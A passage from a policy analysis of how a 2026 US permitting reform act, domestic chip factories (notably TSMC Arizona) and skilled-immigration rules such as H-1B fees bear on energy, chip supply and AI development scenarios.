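SunZia, a 550-mile power line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, shows how much time the act might have saved. In 2008, its developers applied to cross federal land. The Bureau of Land Management announced a full review in May 2009 and approved the route in January 2015, after a long dispute with the military over a missile range. New Mexico's regulators refused the project a permit in 2018. The developers changed the route, which required a second federal review lasting just under two years. Construction began in September 2023, fifteen years after the application.

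If the agency had met the new deadlines, the first review would have taken a little over two years instead of nearly six, saving about three and a half of the fifteen years. The length of the second review would have changed little. The act's transmission powers might have saved more time, because FERC, the federal energy regulator, can now approve certain interstate lines when a state's process stalls. Most power lines have lacked the federal route around reluctant states that gas pipelines have long had.

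SunZia also shows what tribes stand to lose. In January 2024 the Tohono O'odham Nation and the San Carlos Apache Tribe sued, arguing that the government hadn't properly consulted them about the San Pedro Valley, which they regard as a cultural landscape. A judge refused to halt the work and dismissed the case. An appeals court revived their claim in May 2025, after crews had been building for twenty months. The tribes had few practical ways to stop the project even under the old law, and the new law limits them further.

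The act would have done almost nothing for the Digital Gateway, a plan to build more than 30 data centers beside a Civil War battlefield in Prince William County, Virginia. The county board rezoned the land in December 2023. Neighbors sued, and in August 2025 a state judge voided the rezoning because the county hadn't properly advertised the hearing on it. The dispute concerned zoning and public notice under state law, which Congress did not change. According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), whether a data center goes ahead depends first on community support, and then on state and local permits.

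If very powerful AI arrives within three years, few projects that start a full review today will help, but the act's exemptions for upgrades to existing lines could. According to Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), certain grid upgrades inside existing corridors no longer need NEPA or historic-preservation review. Replacing old wires with ones that carry more power disturbs little new land and also helps if the AI boom fades. This exemption has the best claim of anything in the act to be no-regret, although it also covers some work on gas pipelines.

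### Permits that a later government can't take back

The most disputed part of the act, titled "Project Certainty", generally bars agencies from revoking, suspending or otherwise interfering with the permits of a fully approved project if those permits were in force on or after November 6, 2026. Developers wanted this because recent presidents have cancelled each other's approvals, and Trump has targeted wind farms that already had theirs. House Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Passes Historic Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026) praises the act for ensuring that nobody can cancel permits for political reasons.

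Opponents call these "forever permits". In Texas Public Radio's *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill* (2026), Justin Pidot, a law professor at the University of Arizona, warns that if an outgoing administration issued a thousand permits without following the rules, the next administration couldn't undo them. Bookbinder argues that the government would struggle to enforce almost any federal law against a project with a federal permit.

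Other critics think the protection is too weak. It has exceptions for serious violations and urgent new harm, and a much broader one for action "pursuant to any applicable law or regulation". An administration that disliked wind power might use that broader exception to keep interfering. Only the courts can settle which critics are closer to right. Cox, Castle & Nicholson advise developers to treat the provision as meaningful but untested protection.

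If the strong reading prevails, this part of the act fails the no-regret test because it is hard to reverse. A badly set deadline does little harm because Congress can change it for the next project, but a permit can stay in force after the evidence that justified it has changed. The provision could also hinder an agreed slowdown. If the United States promised China that it would close some large training sites, agencies might be unable to withdraw federal permits from the power plants and power lines that serve them. Congress could pass a new law, or the government could restrict the training and leave the power plants alone, but either would take time.

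### Lost safeguards and the bargain over clean energy

More than 100 law scholars sent Congress a list of the 12 provisions of the act they consider most harmful. Some of the changes are hard to justify by speed alone. Agencies can ignore research published after they announce a review. They don't have to reopen a historic-preservation review if somebody identifies a historic site after the review begins, even though such a review should catch an unexpected burial ground. Views and noise count as harm to a historic place only if they directly and significantly damage what makes it historic. That helps wind farms and weakens a common tribal objection to them.

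Tribes also object to how Congress passed the act. The sponsors negotiated in private for over a year, and the Senate held no hearings on the bill. Wesley Furlong of the Native American Rights Fund said there had been no engagement with tribes. The sponsors reply that their November amendment included tribal input. The September text made the government's consultation with tribal governments part of the procedure for every interest group, according to Mondaq's *Bipartisan Senate Committee Leaders Release Permitting Reform Text*. Tribes see themselves as governments, not as another group of commenters, so for them this was a loss of standing as well as time.

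Environmental groups disagree about what the bill would do for the climate. Critics expect faster permits to help many of the proposed gas plants seeking a grid connection. The capacity of those plants rose by 86% in 2025 to 253 GW, according to IBTimes UK's *US Energy Bill Promises 'Cheaper, Cleaner Energy', Says Senator*. Supporters answer that most new power is clean. PV Tech's *US planning reform bill gets mixed response from clean energy groups* reports that solar and storage made up around 90% of new American capacity in the first quarter of 2026, and that the main solar trade association welcomed the bill. Representative Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, argued that gas has had easier permitting since 2005 and that renewables are useless without new transmission lines. Bookbinder agrees that the bill improves both renewable permitting and transmission policy.

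The supporters' case depends on who runs the agencies. In November, shortly after Trump called wind turbines a "major loser", Texas Public Radio cited a report that the administration had approved 41 wind projects out of a backlog of roughly 400. Congress did let developers sue over bad-faith delays for damages of 50% to 100% of a project's expected construction cost, but they must first prove an intentional and substantial rise in refusals or delays for their type of project compared with the previous ten years. Agencies don't consistently keep records of those refusals and delays.

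Gas developers can therefore expect benefits from the act now, while wind developers may have to wait for a friendlier president or win a difficult lawsuit. Permits issued in the meantime would stay in force. Over twenty years the new transmission lines could still reduce emissions overall, and no group on either side has shown that they won't. But someone who highly values early emissions cuts or tribal sites can reasonably regret the act in all four cases.

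### Rules for every project and exemptions for AI

Faster permits for every kind of project benefit steelworks, housing and railways as well as AI, so they remain useful if the AI boom ends. An exemption for AI sites alone is of little use without AI demand, and neighbors lose their say whether or not that demand lasts. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to find or create NEPA exclusions for large data centers and to offer federal sites for them.

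Such exemptions also encourage racing more than general reform does, just as a power plant reserved for AI encourages it more than general investment in the grid. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) advertises faster permits, lower costs and American jobs, which gives Beijing little reason to react.

Congress also made data centers pay more of the costs they create. Utilities can't charge other customers for the extra cost of serving a large new data center, and they must get financial guarantees before they build for it. A data center that closes early still owes the money. In the version introduced in September, these rules applied to sites of 20 megawatts or more. A separate instruction to FERC on transmission charges had no minimum size. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Grid Funding from Data Centers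 in BAAJA* that it would make data centers pay $55 billion in transmission costs, $35 billion more than under current policy.

Sources differ on which sites must pay. Pearce (2026), in *Would federal BAAJA permitting reforms require data center developers to pay*, says both new and existing data centers must. Legal 500 interprets the protection for other customers as covering only sites that connect after the law takes effect, and Sheppard's account of the Senate's text also refers to newly connecting sites.

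States also gain options. They can give grid connections first to the data centers that most benefit other customers, instead of in order of application, or require a data center to bring its own power. They can also put data centers behind factories in the queue, which is the opposite of an AI exemption. Using these powers would reduce both the stranded-asset risk and the effect on racing, but a state eager for data centers could leave most of these powers unused.

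### Does silencing objections create a backlash?

Opposition to data centers was already strong. Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security company, counted $64 billion of American data center projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. The figure relies on developers' announced budgets, and $46 billion of it was for projects that were delayed, some perhaps only briefly. By the November 2026 midterms, anger over data centers and electricity prices had helped elect a wave of Democrats who promised to clamp down on them, according to Scripps News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill aimed at lowering electricity costs*. Oregon's senators tried to amend the bill to ban data centers on public land but failed to get a vote.

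Nobody can yet say whether the act will make this worse. People who no longer get a federal hearing can still turn to county boards, state legislatures and elections, and a moratorium on data centers stops far more projects than a lawsuit over one of them. The Digital Gateway ruling shows another risk, because a missing public notice delayed the developers longer than giving notice would have. But much of the anger is about electricity bills. If the new charging rules convince people that data centers cover their own costs, opposition could fall even though the public has less say in federal reviews.

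The charging rules may arrive too late to have that effect. FERC has 270 days to revise its policy on transmission charges, and under the September timetable its rule on a cheaper, interruptible service might not be final for about two and a half years. Faster permits and weaker lawsuits could have an effect sooner, so residents may see new construction before any relief on their bills. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and those who opposed the act wanted to wait and write a better one. Trump can veto any repeal until January 2029, so the first restrictions are more likely to come from states and counties.

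## Are domestic chip factories worth their cost?

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. If a war, a blockade or a severe earthquake stopped Taiwan's factories, companies everywhere would run short of processors for phones, cars and hospital equipment as well as for AI data centers. A country that made some of these chips itself would lose less. Domestic chip factories are therefore a kind of insurance, and the argument for them holds whether or not powerful AI ever arrives.

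Supporters can also point to a market failure. Apple or Nvidia may pay something for a second source of its own chips, but neither has a reason to protect a carmaker or a hospital that couldn't buy chips in a shortage. It is harder to say how much protection the factories give for the money.

### Four steps to an AI chip

| Step | What happens | Who does most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers draw the circuits with specialised software | American companies such as Nvidia and AMD, which own no chip factories |
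| Fabrication | A factory, or fab, prints the circuits on discs of silicon called wafers | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan |
| Memory | Other fabs make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly | SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States |
| Packaging | A plant joins the processor and its memory into one unit | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan |

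In 2025 Nvidia celebrated the first wafer of Blackwell, its AI processor, from TSMC's fab in Arizona. But the chips on a wafer must be packaged before they can be used, and TrendForce (2025) reported in June 2025 that TSMC had shipped the first chips from Arizona to Taiwan for advanced packaging. During a blockade of Taiwan, an American fab that relied on this arrangement would produce AI processors that nobody could finish. TSMC plans packaging plants in Arizona, but packaging capacity is scarce even in Taiwan. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth.

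Memory is another bottleneck. SK hynix had over 56% of the market for high-bandwidth memory in early 2026, and three companies took more than 90% of the revenue from DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, according to The Korea Times' *What U.S.' tariff push means for Korea's semiconductor industry* (2026). AI has made all kinds of memory scarce because the same companies have switched production lines to the type that AI chips need, so phone and computer makers now pay much more for ordinary memory. Wei said that rising component prices were hurting sales of cheaper consumer devices, and joked that he envied a memory company's 86% gross margin. A new processor fab in Arizona does not ease this shortage and, if anything, makes it worse, since each extra AI processor needs memory too.

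Fabs also depend on foreign machines and materials. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Some chipmaking equipment contains rare earths, metals whose export China restricts. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC has begun to look for equipment that uses less of them. If a crisis cut off foreign suppliers, American fabs could keep running for a while, but not indefinitely.

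### What American policy has bought

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing and research, including $39 billion to encourage companies to build factories. TSMC won up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. The law's tax credit may be worth far more. It originally repaid 25% of a company's investment in a qualifying plant, and Congress raised this to 35% in 2025. If half of the $265 billion that TSMC has pledged to invest in the United States qualified, the credit would be worth about $46 billion, seven times the grant.

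TSMC's plans have grown quickly from the $12 billion it announced in 2020. On December 4, 2026, at a ceremony in Phoenix with President Trump, Wei announced another $100 billion, for a possible total of $365 billion. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) reports that formal statements by TSMC and the government still list $265 billion. TSMC has not committed to a firm timetable for either figure. When analysts asked in July about the schedule for the previous $100 billion, Wei said it would depend on the market.

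The results so far are smaller but real. TSMC's first Arizona fab began volume production in late 2024 and now contributes to profits, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). It is supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). TSMC employs 3,500 people in the state, according to *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. TSMC has finished building a second fab, which should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

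It is hard to tell how much of this the government caused. TSMC chose Arizona two years before the CHIPS Act, and its American customers want more capacity there. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, credits the act with the scale and schedule of the Arizona fabs, but not their existence. That seems fair, and it means taxpayers have paid partly for construction that would have happened anyway.

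Intel, the main American company that both designs and manufactures advanced processors, shows that money alone doesn't bring a factory customers. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion of unpaid grants and other awards into a stake of about 10% in the company. *GPS-Bench* concludes that this changed Intel's ownership but not its pace of construction. Intel had already postponed its Ohio fab, originally due in 2025, to 2030 or later, partly because it lacked customers. Unlike a grant, the stake means taxpayers can profit if the shares rise. But the government now owns part of one chipmaker while it sets tariffs and subsidies for that company's competitors.

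The Trump administration also uses tariffs. A 25% tariff on some chips took effect in January 2026, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has threatened tariffs of up to 100% on Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers that don't invest in the United States. He said in September that a broad chip tariff would exempt companies that commit to American manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The administration had not announced that tariff by late November.

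Taiwan obtained preferential treatment for its chips in agreements signed in January and February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. In UDN's report on the American chip tariffs (2026), Taiwan's vice premier said the terms were no duty within a quota and at most 15% above it, alongside a pledge by Taiwanese companies to invest $250 billion. Tariffs cost the treasury nothing, but chip buyers pay for them, so they hide part of the price of the insurance.

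Congress has also removed one source of delay. A federal grant can trigger an environmental review of a chip factory, but an October 2024 law exempted many CHIPS Act projects, including those under construction by the end of that year. Pollution laws still apply. The exemption costs the government little and helps fabs that are nearly ready to build. However, chip plants use a lot of water and some long-lasting chemicals, and without a review their neighbors lose a public study of the effects.

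### What does it cost to make chips in Arizona?

Estimates of the extra cost range from under 10% to several hundred percent, mostly because they measure different things. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, a chip research company, estimates that TSMC pays less than 10% more to process a wafer in Arizona than in Taiwan, according to *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive* in Tom's Hardware. This is plausible because most of a wafer's cost comes from machines, which cost about the same in both places.

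Lisa Su, the head of AMD, expects chips from Arizona to cost 5% to 20% more, as investingLive (2025) reported. The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times put the premium at roughly 30% per wafer, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s U.S. Investment Could Lead to 15% Price Hike* (2025).

Construction costs differ much more. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) cites a comment by Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, that a new American fab would cost 150% more, but argues that this figure reflects a first fab at a new site with an unskilled workforce. Digital Citizen's *TSMC Says US Chip Fabs Cost Up to Five Times More* gives a higher figure. TSMC has a reason to stress its costs while it negotiates over prices and subsidies.

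TSMC's margins suggest that the premium is well above 10% while fabs are new. The company expects its overseas fabs to cut its gross margin, the share of sales left after manufacturing costs, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. If these fabs make 15% of its sales, which is a guess, a 3-point cut to the company-wide margin would mean a margin about 20 points lower at the overseas fabs. TSMC spends about a third of its revenue on manufacturing, so costs there would be more than 50% higher than in Taiwan. That estimate includes start-up costs and less advanced fabs in other countries, so it probably overstates the lasting premium in Arizona. Su's range is a better guide for the next few years because she buys the chips.

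AI companies can easily afford such a premium. If manufacturing makes up a third of a wafer's price, a 10% rise in manufacturing costs adds only about 3% to that price, and the wafer is a small part of what Nvidia charges for a finished chip.

### Does the country learn enough to justify the subsidy?

Some economists defend chip subsidies because chipmakers learn by doing. A factory that has made more wafers ruins a smaller share of them, so its costs fall with experience. If that experience stayed within the country, a temporary subsidy could create an industry that no longer needed one.

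*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) combines a history of government support with a model of the industry. Its preliminary estimates show that learning by doing exists but is smaller than people commonly believe, and that much of it spills over to other countries. Some of the knowledge moves abroad through technology transfers, suppliers and "fabless" clients, companies like Nvidia that design chips and work closely with the fabs that make them.

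A government that subsidises a fab to get ahead of other countries will therefore give away part of what it pays for. The same result is good news for Arizona, because its fabs can use what TSMC's engineers learned in Taiwan. But Goldberg and colleagues warn that nobody can take such spillovers for granted, since companies decide whom to share knowledge with. Governments can interfere too. Taiwan's has said that it will carefully evaluate the use of TSMC's 2-nanometer technology in the United States, according to Xataka On's *The U.S. Wins*. ("2-nanometer" is the name of a generation of chips, and smaller numbers are newer.)

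Learning is thus a weak reason for a large subsidy, and most of the case has to rest on insurance.

### The insurance sum

The yearly premium consists of public support and higher prices. A tax credit of $46 billion and grants of $6.6 billion, spread over 15 years without interest, come to about $3.5 billion a year. If the American fabs sell chips that would cost $25 billion a year in Taiwan, and charge 10% more for them, customers pay an extra $2.5 billion, which brings the premium to $6 billion a year. Both the $25 billion and the share of investment that earns the credit are assumptions.

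The loss is harder to estimate. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, calculated that a one-year halt in Taiwan would cost the world's electronics makers about $490 billion in revenue. That figure measures lost revenue worldwide rather than harm to one country, and the world now depends more on Taiwan's chips than it did then. A $500 billion loss to the United States is therefore only a rough working figure.

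Suppose the American factories would prevent 20% of that loss, or $100 billion. The insurance would then break even at a 6% yearly chance of a disruption, because 6% of $100 billion equals the $6 billion premium. A 6% yearly chance amounts to a 46% chance of at least one disruption in ten years. If the price premium were 30% instead of 10%, the break-even chance would rise to 11% a year.

| Share of the loss that the factories prevent | Break-even yearly chance if the loss is $500 billion | If the loss is $1 trillion |
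|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 12% |
| 10% | 12% | 6% |
| 20% | 6% | 3% |
| 40% | 3% | 1.5% |

Nobody has a reliable figure for the yearly chance of a blockade. At 1%, this insurance would be worth $1 billion a year, a sixth of its price, but it would be cheap if a blockade were likely within a few years. A government may also sensibly pay more than the expected loss, as homeowners do for fire insurance, because a very large loss all at once does more harm than the same amount spread over decades.

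The table keeps the premium fixed, but a larger share requires more factories. The first ones prevent the most harm per dollar if the government can direct their output to the most urgent users, such as the armed forces and hospitals. Suppose a second set of factories costs another $6 billion a year and prevents only another 10% of the loss. It would break even at 12%, compared with 6% for the first set. The first set can therefore be worth its cost even if the second is not.

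The production steps missing at home matter even more. If AI chips still have to be packaged in Taiwan, domestic factories prevent almost none of the loss of AI chips, however many wafers they make. A relatively cheap packaging plant could then raise the value of every fab in the country. This is a good reason to subsidise the scarcest steps first, and to check what else would have to keep working for each new fab to be useful.

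The size of the loss depends on the pace of AI. Wei's company earned 66% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 from high-performance computing, which includes AI, 22% from smartphones and 4% from cars. After an AI investment bust the loss would be smaller, but people would still need chips for other uses, such as phones and cars. If the bust halved the loss, the break-even chance would double to 12%. With very powerful AI, a year without new chips could cost far more than $1 trillion. The insurance therefore has some value in all four cases, but only a limited amount is likely to be worth buying in every one. It is a low-regret policy rather than a no-regret one, because if Taiwan keeps producing, the country will have paid for insurance it never used.

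For some users, stockpiling chips is a cheaper way to protect against supply disruptions. A carmaker can store simple chips for years, but an AI developer's stored processors would quickly become outdated.

### Most of the new fabs would miss an early arrival

TSMC took about three and a half years to go from starting construction of its first Arizona fab to volume production. At that pace, the phase begun in December 2026 would start volume production in mid-2030, too late for the early-arrival case, in which very powerful AI would already exist. The second fab would be ready in time, and the third might be, since Chen reports that TSMC will start moving equipment into it in September 2027. TSMC committed to both long ago, so a new subsidy can do little in this case except perhaps speed them up.

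Wei says that developing a new chip technology, building the capacity and reaching full production takes five to seven years, with no shortcuts. Elon Musk hopes to be faster. Observer reports that his Terafab project aims for volume production in the second half of 2028, though he admits considerable uncertainty about the date. TSMC also stabilises each new process in Taiwan before transferring it abroad. Developers who want the newest chips will therefore depend on Taiwan even after the Arizona fabs open, and those fabs will need experienced foreign engineers to reach full production.

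### Subsidy contests and half-empty fabs

Other governments have responded with their own subsidies. The European Union's Chips Act came into force within thirteen months of the American one, and Japan, South Korea and China have also committed large sums. Goldberg and colleagues found that China's support for chips is not exceptional after adjusting for the size of its market.

Economists disagree about whether such contests are wasteful. In the model in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026), competing subsidies and tariffs can leave both sides better off than no intervention. This applies to products that become more useful as more people use them, because companies left alone would make too little. Nvidia's chips may fit that description, since they attract more software as they spread, but a contract fab doesn't fit it well. *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies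 in the Global Economy* (2024) also finds gains for most major economies, but only if governments set their subsidies accurately. When its model set China's subsidies at random, from a tenth of the best level to nearly double, China gained little and often lost. Real governments don't know the best level, so they run a similar risk.

Competition between allies for fabs is especially wasteful when the fabs are meant as insurance. A fab in Japan would also keep running during a blockade of Taiwan, and American companies could buy from it. If each ally builds its own fabs, together they pay several times for much the same protection. An agreement to share output in a crisis would cost less, but each government would have to trust its allies not to keep the chips for themselves.

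An investment bust would also test the factories. Wei told analysts that each customer gives him an honest forecast of its demand, but that the combined total is too high because chief executives are aggressive. TSMC therefore checks whether its customers' data centers are actually being built. Wei expects strong demand until about 2029 or 2030 but isn't sure whether it will dip before then.

If demand collapsed, TSMC would probably delay the phases it hadn't started, and its shareholders would bear most of the loss on the rest. The fabs also have other uses. TSMC already converts equipment from one generation of chips to the next and shifts production between generations, so phone chips could fill some of the empty space. The risk to the public is that a company with half-empty fabs in two countries has a reason to close the more expensive ones, which are in Arizona. The United States could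 then lose its protection against losing Taiwan at a time when nobody was thinking about it. A government that wants this protection should therefore pay to keep fabs open and able to produce, not only to build them.

### Would moving production leave Taiwan less protected?

Many people in Taiwan call its chip industry a "silicon shield". They argue that the United States would defend factories it can't do without, and that China would hesitate to start a war that destroyed factories it also needs. As production moves to Arizona, both would have less to lose. Trump sometimes accuses Taiwan of having "stolen" the American chip market, according to Boursorama's *Trump va donner le coup d'envoi des travaux d'extension de TSMC*. That gives Taiwan little reason to expect him to defend it out of friendship.

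Others doubt that the shield protects Taiwan much. The United States supported Taiwan for decades before Taiwan made advanced chips, partly because of the island's position off the Chinese coast. American export controls have already cut China off from TSMC's best AI chips, so Beijing has less to lose than the theory assumes. Dependence on Taiwan's chips might also make an American president readier to give in to a blockade, for fear of an immediate shortage. Lutnick argued in 2025 that the United States could protect Taiwan better if it made half the chips it needs. Taiwan's government rejected a fifty-fifty split.

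Chip production is also moving to the United States more slowly than headlines suggest, and the country will still depend heavily on Taiwan for the next several years. TSMC is building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, and it told investors in January 2026 that a significant share of its 2-nanometer capacity would be in the United States but that Taiwan would remain its main base, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call.

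This dispute matters more to the insurance calculation than the cost of wafers does. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, and American factories could not prevent most of that loss. If moving production raised the yearly chance of war by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected cost would be $10 billion a year, more than the $6 billion premium. If it lowered the chance by the same amount, the factories would be worth their premium even if nobody ever needed their chips. No one can measure an effect that small, so a government that builds the fabs is relying on a judgment about deterrence, even if it doesn't realise it. It can reduce the risk by making its other commitments to Taiwan clearer as the fabs open.

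### More compute, or the same compute elsewhere?

Domestic chip factories speed up a race only if they add to the world's supply of AI chips, or if rivals believe they will. AI chips are in short supply. TSMC's management said in January 2026 that its supply of wafers was limiting AI more than electricity was, because the big cloud companies had planned their power years ahead. By July, packaging capacity was also limiting TSMC's customers.

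Much of the Arizona capacity probably replaces fabs that TSMC would otherwise have built in Taiwan. TSMC plans its total capacity around customer demand, and an ASML machine installed in Phoenix can't also run in Taiwan. But some of the Arizona capacity may add to the total if Taiwan is running short of room to expand. The same managers named Taiwan's electricity supply as a leading concern, and TSMC says it is building as fast as it can in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan at once. The evidence doesn't show how large each effect is.

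In peacetime, moving chip production to the United States barely changes the American lead over China, because American companies already buy most of TSMC's AI chips. If Taiwan's output were lost, however, American developers could still get some new chips from the domestic factories. Beijing may find these factories less alarming than a new training site, or it may take them as a sign that Washington is preparing for a conflict.

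Packaging and memory plants involve a sharper trade-off. They add the most to the insurance, because American wafers are of little use in a crisis without them. But they also relieve the AI industry's tightest shortages, so they are the most likely to make the next frontier models arrive sooner. A government that wanted the insurance without the extra speed could build plants that normally supply makers of phones, cars and military equipment but can switch to AI chips in an emergency. That would cost more, and AI companies would press to use the capacity straight away.

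## Does admitting more skilled immigrants help in every case?

Unlike power plants and chip factories, skilled immigration can help even if very powerful AI arrives early, because an experienced engineer can start work within months of getting a visa. It also doesn't leave the public paying for an empty building after a bust, because the employer pays the salary.

Chip factories also depend on skilled immigrants. The New York Times reported in 2024 that about half of TSMC's 2,200 workers in Arizona had come from Taiwan. In September 2025 immigration agents detained 475 people, more than 300 of them South Koreans, at a battery factory that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Hyundai's chief executive expected the raid to delay the factory by at least two to three months. A government that subsidises a factory but keeps out the people who can start it up wastes part of the subsidy.

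The market failure here is a quota on skilled work visas. Congress set the main limit at 65,000 a year in 1990 and added 20,000 in 2004. Apart from a temporary increase around 2000, the limit hasn't changed with demand, so employers often can't hire foreign workers who want the job.

### The routes in late 2026

| Route | What it allows | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Optional Practical Training (OPT) | Foreign graduates of American universities can work for one year, or three in science and engineering | Unchanged, but the government has proposed fees of up to $100,000 per student |
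| H-1B | Graduates with a job offer can work for up to six years; 85,000 new visas a year, with no limit for universities and nonprofit research bodies | The lottery now favors better-paid jobs; courts have blocked one large fee and the government has proposed another |
| O-1 | People with "extraordinary ability" can work with no annual limit | Outside the H-1B lottery and its fees |
| Employment green card | Permanent residence for about 140,000 people a year, including families, with a limit for each country | Long waits, especially for Indians; applications from eight large employers suspended |

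Many foreign AI researchers come to the United States as students, work temporarily under Optional Practical Training (OPT), and then need an H-1B visa to stay long enough to get a green card. The H-1B is typically the only practical way for a skilled foreigner to work there long term, according to *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates For FY 2025* (2025) from the National Foundation for American Policy, which studies immigration. The O-1 visa suits people with a record of prizes and influential papers, which new graduates seldom have.

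The last step has become less certain too. The labor secretary has stopped processing green-card labor certifications for eight companies, including Microsoft, during an investigation, as Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (2026) reports. (In a labor certification, an employer shows that it couldn't find a qualified American for the job.)

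### What the $100,000 fee did

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they brought from abroad. Foreign graduates already in the country were exempt. In December a judge in Washington upheld the fee, but in June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down as a tax the president had no authority to impose. In July an appeals court refused to restore it during the government's appeal, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026). A California judge also ruled against the fee in September. The government still couldn't collect it in November, but employers had to plan for its possible return, according to Legal 500's *Nora Katz Outlines H-1B Fee Considerations For Healthcare Employers* (2026).

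While the fee was in force, petitions for workers abroad fell by 91.2%, according to government data cited by the Institute for Progress. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) calls this a short-term shock. But the decline grew from 81% in the first full month to over 97% in the last, and we would expect it to shrink if employers were getting used to the fee. Still, some may have been waiting for the courts to rule.

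More than 180,000 people already in the country had entered the previous H-1B lottery, over twice the number of visas, according to *$100K H-1B Entry Fee Did Not Reduce H-1B Visas* from the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors less immigration. Employers could therefore fill the quota without paying the fee, and fewer than a hundred fees seem to have been paid. In Bloomberg Government's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework*, law firms reported that well over half of their clients' entries won in 2026, up from about a third before.

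The fee may therefore have harmed AI research less than the 91% suggests. *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026), by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that only 11.5% of workers subject to the fee had a master's degree or higher, compared with 63.8% of those exempt. A new lottery rule also gives each entry one to four chances, depending on how the offered pay compares with the going rate for that job and area. The paper projects that the fee and the rule together would raise the share of winners with doctorates from 5.7% to as much as 9.5%.

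The fees DHS has proposed since then are more dangerous because they would also apply to graduates of American universities. In August it proposed charging $103,265 for every H-1B petition under the annual limit. In October, *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed charging $70,000 for a student's first period of work under Optional Practical Training (OPT) and $30,000 for each later one. The university would pay, but could pass the cost on to the student or employer, according to National Law Review's *DHS Proposes New OPT Fees* (2026). The new fees would total $203,265 for a graduate who worked for three years on OPT and then moved to an H-1B. DHS wants the H-1B fee to help pay for the immigration system, and says the OPT fee would combat fraud and protect American workers.

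The H-1B fee alone, spread over six years, would add about 14% to the cost of a $122,000 salary. A frontier AI company could pay that for a leading researcher, but a start-up or a small supplier to a chip factory might not be able to. A high fee therefore favors AI specialists even though it applies to every occupation.

The Institute for Progress compared five estimates of how much a fee of about $100,000 would reduce demand, ranging from 63% to 91%. It calculates that the annual quota would stay full unless demand fell by about 65%. The institute wants more skilled immigration, and one of the five estimates comes from its own survey of employers, who had a reason to exaggerate. But the lowest estimate, 63%, comes from the economist George Borjas, whose work DHS used to argue that the quota would still fill.

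Courts have protected foreign students from some other restrictions. In November 2026 one judge struck down a rule limiting most students' stays to four years, and another suspended limits on internships during a degree, according to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026). But even rules that never take effect may discourage students. The Institute of International Education found that 17% fewer new foreign students enrolled in the fall of 2025 than a year earlier. Departures are harder to track because the United States doesn't regularly count people who emigrate.

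Restricting skilled immigration is harder to reverse than it looks. Although a government can reverse a visa rule within a year, it can't easily get back a student who has chosen Toronto instead.

### Do more visas bring more inventions?

Shai Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States*, identified immigrant inventors by the age at which they received a Social Security number. Immigrants made up 16% of inventors but produced 23% of patents, and about the same share when patents were weighted by citations or economic value. The premature death of an immigrant inventor reduced surviving co-inventors' output more than the premature death of a native did. Including this effect on collaborators, Bernstein and colleagues attribute 36% of American innovation to immigrants.

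This is good evidence that past immigration was valuable, but it concerns people who had already succeeded as inventors. A government deciding whether to issue another 10,000 visas needs to know what the next recipients would add.

Visa lotteries provide better evidence, because chance decides which companies get workers. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen, in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (2022), compared companies that won and lost in the lotteries for 2006 and 2007. Winning an extra visa had no significant effect on a company's patents, and the results were precise enough to rule out even moderate gains. The new workers largely replaced other workers at the company. There was also some evidence that average wages fell and profits rose.

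Those lotteries were small because they covered only applications that arrived as the quota ran out. *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan et al., 2024) used Census Bureau records to study the first large lottery, held in April 2007. Companies that won grew more and were more likely to survive, and the study found no net loss of jobs there for college-educated Americans. Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner (2022) found that start-ups with better luck in the lottery were more likely to raise further money and to produce influential patents.

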